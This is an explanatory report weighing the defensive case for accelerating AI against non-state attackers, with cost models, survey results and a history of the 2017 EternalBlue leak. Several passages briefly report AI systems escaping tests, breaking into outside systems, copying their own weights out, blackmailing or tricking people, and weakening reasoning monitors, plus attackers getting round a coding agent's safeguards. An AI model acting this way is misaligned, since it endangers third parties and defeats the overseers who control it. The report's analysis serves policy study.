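# Threats from criminals, terrorists and rogue developers as a reason to accelerate AI

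## The argument that defence requires frontier AI

AI companies and governments often justify building stronger AI quickly by arguing that criminals, terrorists or reckless developers will soon have dangerous AI systems, and that only systems as good or better can defend against them. Even people alarmed by the pace of AI take this argument seriously. Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Most of his essay, *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, is a warning that nobody is prepared for what the leading AI companies are building.

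### The argument as OpenAI's chief scientist makes it

Pachocki begins by arguing that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems and at escaping the ones that contain them. He concludes that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure and affect much of the world without a body. Defenders currently have what he calls a narrow window to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure.

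If someone trains a very capable agent to commit crimes and deploys it, Pachocki expects it to go further than its operator intended, because it may generalise from the malice in its training to more extreme malice. Misuse by a person and misbehaviour by a machine would then be hard to tell apart. Some agents would pursue their own objectives and get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. He also warns of dangerous technologies that AI might make possible, such as engineered pathogens. He concludes that the world will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent protective measures. This AI must also be aligned, by which he means that it tries to do the right thing by human standards.

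The argument depends heavily on the AI being aligned, and much of the essay explains why no one can yet be sure that it is. Pachocki writes that rewarding a model for good behaviour works well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of the text it learned from. That effect can fail when they later train the model hard on difficult objectives, since the model may learn to twist decent-sounding reasoning to support whatever reaches the goal. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this check less and less.

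He hedges the defensive argument heavily. He says the need for defence must not become an "excuse for recklessness", and he finds the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. He thinks no lab has a good enough answer to alignment or monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for long. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns and wants mandatory safety bars enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also says OpenAI is steering its research towards AI that improves AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denies that researchers should collectively try to greatly accelerate the field.

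So Pachocki puts safety first when it conflicts with defence. He is less clear on why defence needs *smarter* models. His one concrete recommendation for the present, to use the narrow window, concerns models that already exist.

### Who the defenders are up against

Pachocki writes of dangers from "other AI" without saying whose. The narrower argument, about criminals, terrorists and rogue developers, concerns non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. The term is broader than "terrorist", and deliberately so in international law. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, about a Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction, gives the definition as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers ransomware gangs, lone hobbyists and OpenAI, so calling someone a non-state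 actor does not imply that they are dangerous.

It also excludes hackers who work for a government, which matters when reading the evidence. In 2025 attackers got a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The case is good evidence of what AI can do for an attacker, but much weaker evidence that criminals are already doing the same.

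A rogue developer is one who builds dangerous AI recklessly or with intent to harm. Rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions its operators did not intend. Neither implies the other, since a careful company can produce a rogue AI and a criminal's AI may do exactly as it is told. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also puts malicious use and possible loss of control in separate categories of risk, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the word "rogue" altogether. Much of the press used it when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, but the two blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and isolated the test badly. Unlike a ransomware gang, a rogue AI can come from the same laboratory that is building the defence.

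A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months if more capable ones are developed.

### Why a gang is not a rival state

People often cite rival governments as a reason to build AI faster, but that argument does not carry over to criminals because a gang, unlike a government, cannot train a frontier model. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower who learns what worked can therefore avoid much of this expense, but even $500 million is out of reach for nearly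 every criminal or terrorist group.

Such groups can use somebody else's model by renting one and getting round its safeguards, stealing one, or downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, run and modify. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at four months on general ability, as of May 2026, and six to seven months on hacking and related skills, as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026.

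A rival state with its own programme reaches a dangerous capability more or less on its own schedule, but a gang gets it only after the leading developers have reached it and it has had time to spread. If developers reach some hacking skill in January and it takes six months to spread, gangs have it in July. If the developers hurry and reach it the previous October, gangs have it in April. Defenders have six months in both cases, so hurrying gives them no extra time unless it also slows the spread. One developer's restraint may not delay the gangs much either if a competitor reaches the skill at the same time, and the separate argument that careful developers must stay ahead of reckless ones then becomes relevant.

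Criminals, terrorists and rogue developers are also harder to deter than states. Retaliation can reach a state's territory, economy and government, but a gang may be anonymous or live where the police will not arrest it, and some terrorists expect to die in the attack. Deterrence still has some effect, because ransomware crews want to stay out of prison and a reckless company has assets to lose. But because threats are less effective against these groups, protection depends more on making their attacks fail. This supports building strong defences, whether or not they require a frontier model.

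### Use, early access and acceleration

Writers on this subject conflate three claims that call for quite different policies: that defenders should use AI, that they should get early access to it, and that AI should be accelerated, meaning that more capable AI should exist sooner. Suppose an existing model can find flaws in hospital software. A hospital's security team could use it to check the hospital's own systems. The developer could give the makers of hospital software access three months before anyone else. Only training a better model this year instead of next year would be acceleration.

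Few people dispute that defenders should use AI. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the United States to go beyond restricting chips and urging developers to build safely, and to add systems that actively fight malicious AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, argues that AI is widening the gap between what attackers know how to do and what they are able to do, and that defenders will need AI too. Woodward and Rogoyski report the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders must embrace AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do. That recommendation concerns how fast defenders adopt AI, not how fast anyone should train the next model.

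*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the fullest case for early access. It calls the idea "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous ones to everybody except a few selected defenders. In the paper's example, a developer gives an agent that finds flaws in code to vetted security researchers and open-source programmers before releasing it more broadly. Anthropic later did much the same with its restricted programme, Project Glasswing. Denying defenders access altogether is also risky, because attackers can get similar abilities from open models or by theft.

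Someone can accept all of that and still reject acceleration. Early access sometimes even counts against acceleration, because it works by holding a model back from the public.

A fair reply is that early access helps defenders only while their model is better than the attackers'. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so they would soon catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. On this view, defenders need a steady supply of new models to keep their advantage. The reply is strongest for defences that must match attackers continuously, such as watching a network for intruders. It is weaker for repairs, because a flaw that a software maker fixes during the lead stays fixed afterwards, at least for users who install the fix.

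### The six premises

Spelled out, the defensive argument for acceleration needs six premises, and it needs all of them.

| | Premise | An invented case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The non-state threat is serious. | A sect announces that its AI will black out a capital city, and the program turns out to write spam. |
| 2 | Defence lacks frontier capability and not something else. | A gang encrypts a clinic's records after guessing a password that the staff had ignored three warnings to change. |
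| 3 | The capability helps defence more than attack. | A new model finds hundreds of flaws in pipeline controllers that nobody can update, which hands attackers a list of targets and gives operators nothing to install. |
| 4 | Defenders can put it to use in time. | A water company receives an excellent defensive model in March, suffers the attack in June and gets the purchase approved in November. |
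| 5 | Building it does not itself supply the attackers or create a comparable danger. | A laboratory trains a model to catch hackers, and hackers steal the model and use it to break into banks. |
| 6 | No cheaper or safer measure would do as well. | A government funds a frontier model to spot home-made pathogens when a rule that DNA suppliers must check their customers would have stopped the same people. |

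Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the sixth power). This calculation somewhat overstates the case for scepticism, because the premises tend to be true or false together and most of them are matters of degree. A failed premise would show that defence against non-state actors is not the reason to accelerate AI, but acceleration could still be a good idea overall, since people also want better AI for medicine or for profit.

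Supporters tend to pass over premise 2, that capability is what defence lacks. The forum essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* offers one way to support it. It proposes that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against, much as security services need people who can shoot in order to stop terrorists who shoot. The essay relies on analogies rather than firm proof, and allows that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each capability than the attacker. If a lower level will do, last year's model may be enough. Some defences also don't require the attacker's skills at all. For example, a homeowner can stop a burglar with a good lock without knowing how to pick one.

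The evidence from cybersecurity so far tends to count against premise 2. Basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the AI-run campaigns that investigators have seen exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They suggest that the immediate problem may be AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a better tool for finding flaws would add to the backlog, and defenders are short of the people and procedures needed to clear it. That could change as models improve, since a model that also writes, tests and installs repairs would help clear the backlog.

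Premise 5 is that building the capability does not add to the threat. Pachocki's own essay casts more doubt on this premise than on any of the others. He wants powerful aligned AI to guard against rogue agents, but he reports that nobody can yet align or monitor such AI with confidence.

### The plainest case and the plainest complaint

The simplest case for the argument is that attackers will have strong AI anyway. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model for anyone to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in British and American government tests, it completed a simulated 32-step break-in of a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A human expert would need about twenty hours for the same task. People cannot review code or respond to attacks at AI's pace, so software has to do it, and a defender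 with a worse model than the attacker's seems bound to lose eventually.

The simplest objection is that better defences may not reach everyone who needs them. If AI makes attackers and defenders each ten times better, the two effects do not cancel, because everything moves faster, a small mistake does more damage, and anyone without the better defences is worse off than before. A large AI company has security staff and its own best models, while a three-person start-up has neither, nor does a volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of firms rely on. Attackers can also try every weak target at once, while defences have to work in each office, with its old machines and forgotten accounts.

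Published work partly supports the complaint. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that many defenders lack the money and expertise to use AI security tools even when they are available, and points to the daily ransomware attacks on schools and hospitals. Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced defenders to gain while others fall further behind, and they expect the same of countries. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning.

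Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. This supports premise 1, because it shows that attackers can do this with a free model. But it also counts against the argument, because the developers had already found and fixed those flaws. Users were exposed because the update had not reached them, and a smarter model for finding flaws would not have shortened that delay.

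The complaint applies less to software that everyone shares. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, a village school that receives the update is safer even if it has no AI. Stronger models could therefore protect weak organisations by helping developers fix shared software. The models would do much less for the school's own badly configured server, or for a clerk who believes a convincing email.

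## When more capability helps attackers and when it helps defenders

The defensive argument assumes that a more capable model helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Military theorists studied a version of this question long before AI under the name "offence-defence balance", which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

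*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In an earlier example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, a state must spend $3 million to beat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3 to 1 and defence is cheaper. Scholars cared about this ratio because it seemed to affect the risk of war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack is easy, states feel more threatened by each other and are more tempted to strike first.

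Hackers do not take territory, so applying the offence-defence balance to computers requires deciding what counts as a success and as a cost. Slayton (2017) argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that the balance depends on the value of the operation as well as the costs to each side. For example, a gang that spends $50,000 on a break-in and steals $10,000 has beaten the defence but lost money. Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment facilities. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it was not very effective. Slayton also found that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical machinery instead of information, and that the skill of the organisations on each side matters a great deal. Much of the attackers' apparent natural advantage comes from their simpler goals and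 from badly managed defences.

Whether more AI capability helps attackers or defenders therefore depends on who is attacking whom, and for what, even within cybersecurity. The same model could make a browser company safer and a dental clinic less safe.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes further and doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. People use "balance" to mean the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage, the difficulty of the work and several other things. Even the spending figures are ambiguous. Some analysts conclude that attacking is easier because defenders spend far more, but attacks can also be expensive, and estimates of their cost vary widely. Lohn writes that the goal is to push the balance further towards defence, whoever is ahead. That is sensible advice for choosing between security policies, but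 the case for acceleration depends on the more specific claim that better models for everybody would push the balance in that direction.

### What happens when both sides get more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. They start with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and use it to measure the balance in two ways. One is to fix a level of success and divide D by the smallest A that achieves it, so a larger number means an easier attack. The other is to fix the ratio between the two budgets, for example at one to one, and see how well the attacker does as both grow.

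The older definitions often relied on an unstated assumption that only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters, so if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million must just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a border wall to show why this need not hold. An attacker can walk through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done notably better.

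Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides spend little, extra money mostly helps the attacker, who can look for places the defender has not covered. Once both sides spend a lot, the defender covers nearly everything, and an attacker who puts in more effort mostly finds places that are already guarded. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. They think it may also hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. They expect it to matter for AI because AI in effect increases the number of flaws each side can discover.

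*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that software attackers have the advantage early on because they can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. But it adds that a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps looking can in principle find them all.

### A program with a hundred flaws

A calculation made for this report, using invented numbers, shows how this works and how easily it can fail. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Defenders fix a share q of the flaws they find, and a fix counts only if it reaches the machines attackers want to break into. A better model raises p for both sides.

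Attackers find 100p flaws on average. The defenders have also found and fixed each of these with probability qp, so the attackers are left with an average of 100p(1 − qp) usable flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find (q = 1) | Usable flaws if defenders fix a tenth of what they find (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 47.5 |
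| 0.9 | 9 | 81.9 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of flaws attackers can use rises and then falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. When the chance of finding each flaw goes from 0.1 to 0.5, attackers find five times as many flaws, and defenders still miss half of them. At 0.9, defenders miss very few. But if defenders fix only a tenth of the flaws they find, the number attackers can use never falls. At 0.9, attackers have about eight times as many usable flaws as they began with, even though defenders have found about 90 of the 100.

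The formula also implies that when a better model raises p, defenders gain only if q times the sum of the old and new values of p is more than 1. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they must fix more than 71 per cent of what they find (1 divided by 1.4). If they fix half or less, no improvement in the models helps them in this setting, because the two values of p cannot add up to more than 2. In practice, q might be close to 1 for a browser that updates itself and close to 0 for a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

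If defenders fix nearly everything, the middle of the capability range is the most dangerous part, and there is a case for accelerating to get through it quickly. That case fails if fixing is slow. Faster progress may even lower q by adding to the backlog of repairs.

The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If defenders instead find 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers still find 50 per cent, fixing everything the defenders find leaves the attackers with 5 usable flaws rather than 25. If defenders fix only a tenth of what they find, the attackers have 45.5 rather than 47.5. So defenders gain a lot from having a better model than the attackers if they fix the flaws they find, but almost nothing if they leave most of them unfixed.

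It also assumes that the two sides search independently, which they may not do if they use similar models. If each side finds 50 flaws and the defenders fix all of theirs, the attackers are left with none if both found the same flaws, and with all 50 if there was no overlap. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025) treats whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find as an open empirical question. If they do, a defender with the best model has little to fear from an attacker with last year's. If weaker models sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, as happens with human researchers, even a defender who always has the better model will leave some flaws unfixed.

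The fixed total of 100 flaws is probably the least realistic assumption. Companies keep adding code, and Murphy and Stone note that even repairs can introduce new flaws. Withers thinks that sufficiently complex software, at least as developers write it now, contains an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. In that case p may never get close to 1, and the turn in favour of defence may never come. But AI could also reduce the total, for example by helping programmers prove mathematically that code has certain security properties. According to Murphy and Stone, Lohn expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending, but also to help design products with fewer flaws.

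Finally, the number of flaws does not show how many break-ins will succeed, because an attacker often needs only one flaw. Even if both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws and defenders fix everything they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one usable flaw remains. But some attacks need several flaws in a row, and fixing one of them can stop the attack.

### Running costs, and firms that barely defend themselves

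Withers believes that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. Automated tools can monitor a large network continuously and respond as fast as an automated attack, and defenders can pool their data while criminals have to work in secret. These tools have also been cheap enough for a defender to use everywhere.

Frontier models may change that because they are expensive to run and often do better when they run for longer. Suppose a thorough examination of one program by the best model costs $1,000. A bank with 1,000 programs must pay $1 million to examine them all, while a gang can pick one and pay $1,000. Withers notes that the price of any given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but that developers keep launching their newest models at high prices. Defenders can therefore afford to use older capabilities on all their programs but the newest ones only on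 some. This is a problem for the defensive argument, because it suggests that attackers gain most from the newest models. The problem is smaller for shared software, where the maker can pay for one examination on behalf of millions of users.

Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools than defenders can. A gang can try again if its AI agent botches a break-in, but an AI agent that installs a bad repair may shut down a hospital. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption, including at airports, with no attacker involved. Withers gives these dangers more space than the benefits to defenders, but says this is because a shift towards attackers would do so much harm, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

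Murphy and Stone argue that the offence-defence balance is the wrong measure for many firms because it assumes that defenders notice a risk and spend money on it. The firms they call trailing-edge organisations run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. Trailing-edge organisations have survived partly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets.

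Cheaper attacks would end the protection that some firms get from being unprofitable to attack. If an attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of bringing in a $20,000 ransom, the expected return is $2,000, so the attacker loses $3,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500. Even if defence also became ten times cheaper, leaving the ratio of costs unchanged, a firm that spends nothing on defence would not benefit, and it would now be worth attacking.

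Money and staff do not guarantee a good defence either. Murphy and Stone describe how the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and patched its systems within days, except for one old web application it had overlooked. Attackers got in through it that May and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit had warned Equifax about its patch management years earlier. The attackers worked for the Chinese state, but the flaw was public and a criminal gang could have used it too. Equifax needed a complete list of its own computers rather than a better tool for discovering unknown flaws.

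### Months gained and months lost

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides get the same models at the same time. Defenders may get them first, and people who want to accelerate AI often say that doing so gives defenders more time. Acceleration gave them no extra time in the earlier example, because a hacking skill always took six months to reach gangs. A second calculation, also original to this report, adds the possibility that attackers get the capability from somebody else.

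Suppose a laboratory develops a dangerous capability in month T, and the capability spreads to attackers L months later. Without the laboratory, attackers would get it from somebody else in month R. They therefore have it in month T + L or month R, whichever comes first, and the defenders' head start is min(T + L, R) − T months. Now suppose the laboratory finishes six months earlier.

| | Laboratory finishes in month 0 | Laboratory finishes in month −6 |
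|---|---|---|
| Attackers get it from the laboratory (L = 8, R = 20) | Attackers have it in month 8. Head start: 8 months | Attackers have it in month 2. Head start: 8 months |
| Attackers get it elsewhere (L = 24, R = 5) | Attackers have it in month 5. Head start: 5 months | Attackers have it in month 5. Head start: 11 months |

The top row works like the earlier example. In the bottom row, acceleration gives the defenders six extra months and the attackers none. Acceleration gives defenders more time only against attackers whose AI does not come from the laboratory. Even then, the head start cannot exceed L, so a laboratory that leaks quickly cannot gain much time, however early it starts.

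The fast case also has a disadvantage that the unchanged eight months in the top row do not show. A water company that plans to replace its old control computers by month 6 would finish before the attack in the slow case, but not in the fast one. Preparations that depend on budgets, building work or new laws do not speed up because a laboratory works faster. In the fast case, however, defenders would start fixing flaws six months earlier, which would protect them from human hackers who might have found the same flaws without AI.

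Criminals and terrorists rely on other people's models, so R is the date when a developer other than the leading laboratory releases one they can use. If that developer works independently, R does not change and the bottom row applies. If it learns from the leading laboratory's products, or speeds up because the laboratory has, R moves earlier along with T. If R also moves by six months, the gain in the bottom row disappears.

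### How long the lag is

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months, slightly longer than Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for hacking and related skills. In September 2025, Withers wrote that foreign and open-weight models were "mere months" behind. These models have evidently kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. Copying the leaders would explain this, but so would independent development at a similar speed.

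A single number for the lag between open-weight and closed models can be misleading, because the gap differs from task to task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 included ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gives a score of 57.2 on the same benchmark for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Selected companies were already using Mythos Preview in March, so Kimi K3 was well behind a model at least four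 months older. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do, not with what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Attackers can get a capability before open-weight models catch up. A criminal who rents a closed model and gets round its safeguards does not have to wait. Theft could also cut the wait to almost nothing. Withers points out that a leading model fits into a few terabytes of files and becomes more worth stealing as its hacking skills improve. Withers adds that Anthropic admits its systems could not yet withstand a concerted effort by advanced state attackers. In some simulated tests, models have tried to copy their own parameters to an outside server.

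Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, shortens the lag by sparing the follower some of the work. Ee and Kraprayoon consider it extremely hard to stop. But it requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a model that anyone can buy is more exposed than one that only a few vetted companies can use. A developer can therefore lengthen the lag by restricting who uses its model, whether or not it also hurries to build the next one.

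*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why large developers tend to reach new capabilities first. As chips and training methods improve, a given capability becomes cheaper to build, so more people can afford it. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders build more capable models with the same budget, so they move on to new capabilities as old ones spread. This supports the hope that defenders with access to the leading models can stay ahead of attackers.

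Pilz, Heim and Brown also describe two cases in which the leaders' better models may not be enough for defence. If performance in some field approaches a ceiling, the leaders have little advantage left, and the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Other capabilities may favour attack even when the defender has the better model. In their example, a very capable protein model may still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

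### Making use of the head start

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The buffer helps only if society uses it to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to the lockdowns of the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave countries time to develop and distribute vaccines. China controlled the virus well for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few vulnerable old people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

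Buffers also have drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting a model delays its benefits, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about it.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped to coin the term "differential access", now complain that people understand it too narrowly, as a matter of who gets a model first. They also want to get useful tools to hospitals, ports and water companies, which cannot do much with a login to a powerful model. They propose a government-backed programme that would decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that work in a real hospital network, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on automated detection and patching for hospitals, including simulated hospital networks for testing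 the tools.

In the two calculations, a programme like this raises q and makes better use of L, and neither change requires an earlier T. But Ee and Kraprayoon also give supporters of acceleration a reason to want some better models. Because AI still helps more with finding flaws than with fixing them, they suggest developers could train models in skills that favour defence, such as repairing software and keeping track of an organisation's machines. Progress on those skills could help defenders even if general progress did not.

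There is now some evidence that a head start helps defenders. Mosk compares firms that got Mythos Preview early with Chinese firms that could not get it. Among the firms with early access, the share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This is good evidence for early access, but it isn't evidence for acceleration, because Mosk compares firms with and without an existing model and doesn't compare a world that got the model sooner with one that got it later.

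### What the experts expect

Most published assessments predict that attackers will gain more at first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes this to AI shortening key stages of an attack and making sophisticated flaws easier to exploit. In a survey covered by the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive, 57 per cent of experts said that AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also thought it very likely that AI would improve every defensive skill they were asked about. These answers are compatible because defenders can improve while attackers improve faster.

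Another survey asked specialists in AI and security to rate the future balance from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average rating was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five years and 50 for ten. This looks like the first part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain early and defenders catch up, but on average the specialists did not expect defenders to pull ahead even after ten years. They disagreed a good deal, and about 29 per cent expected defenders to have the advantage within two years.

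*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some evidence against the view that attackers must win. It reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live computer systems at the same time. How often defenders succeeded did not differ by a statistically significant amount from how often attackers got in, even when a defence counted only if the service also stayed available. Attacks that needed several stages often did not finish within the 15 minutes allowed. The results suggest that current models are not inherently better at attack. But real attackers have more than 15 minutes, and the contests leave out most of what makes Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge firms weak, such as forgotten servers and updates that wait for somebody's approval.

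The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, takes no position on whether more capable AI will help attackers or defenders more. It warns that building AI for defence may also speed up attacks, because a tool that finds flaws works for anyone who has it, and that the balance may shift unpredictably. It leaves open how to steer that balance towards safety. The National Academies add that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cybersecurity capabilities or track how they change, so these forecasts rest largely on judgement.

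Part of the disagreement comes from people describing different things. Withers, who thinks AI has helped defenders so far, is describing decades of spam filters, malware detectors and network monitors. The pessimists are mostly thinking of the newest general-purpose models and the next few years. Murphy and Stone are writing about firms that neglect security, and they accept that the best-equipped technology companies may do well.

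Respondents to the second survey also disagreed about whether defenders will act on AI's findings. The pessimists stressed that an attacker needs only one way in, and that defenders are slower than attackers to trust new tools with critical work. One optimist replied that most attacks exploit simple weaknesses, and that AI can take over much of the routine work of preventing them, such as filtering fraudulent emails, installing patches for known flaws and correcting bad settings. That would raise q for the firms that now fix the least, provided somebody installs the AI for them.

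## The leak of the NSA's hacking tools in 2017

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Within three months, attackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The NSA had kept the tool to spy on foreign targets, including terrorists. The leak is therefore directly relevant to the premise that building a capability for protection does not also give it to attackers.

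### A flaw the NSA kept

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network. It let an attacker take over a machine remotely, without the user clicking on anything. Former NSA operators told the New York Times in 2019 that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, which the agency then used in many intelligence and counterterrorism operations.

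The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years, and accounts differ on how carefully it weighed the risk. The former operators said the agency never seriously considered telling Microsoft, but SC Magazine, citing the Washington Post, reported that some staff had wanted to because the tool was so powerful. Hospitals and businesses that ran Windows had the same flaw as the NSA's targets, so the agency could not protect them without losing the tool.

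The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016 with tools for breaking into network equipment from companies such as Cisco. Fortune (2016) reported that some officials had suspected an insider like Edward Snowden and others a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters, but that the investigation's leaders had come to discount both theories. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. The journalist Dan Goodin reported in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA finally warned Microsoft when it learned that the thieves also had EternalBlue.

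### From the patch to the attacks

| Date in 2017 | Days after the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April | 31 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| 13 May | 60 | Microsoft releases emergency patches for Windows XP and other old versions |
| 27 June | 105 | NotPetya begins to spread |

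WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while SC Magazine put the number at more than 300,000. In England the attack disrupted 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and ambulance services. Tripwire, a security company, said that 603 other NHS organisations reported infections, including 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Losses might have been much higher if a security researcher had not found a way to switch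 the worm off on the first evening.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was only partly responsible, because NotPetya also used a second NSA exploit and passwords copied from infected machines. Those passwords let it into computers that had Microsoft's patch.

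The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. The two attacks are therefore evidence of how states, rather than criminals or terrorists, used a leaked tool.

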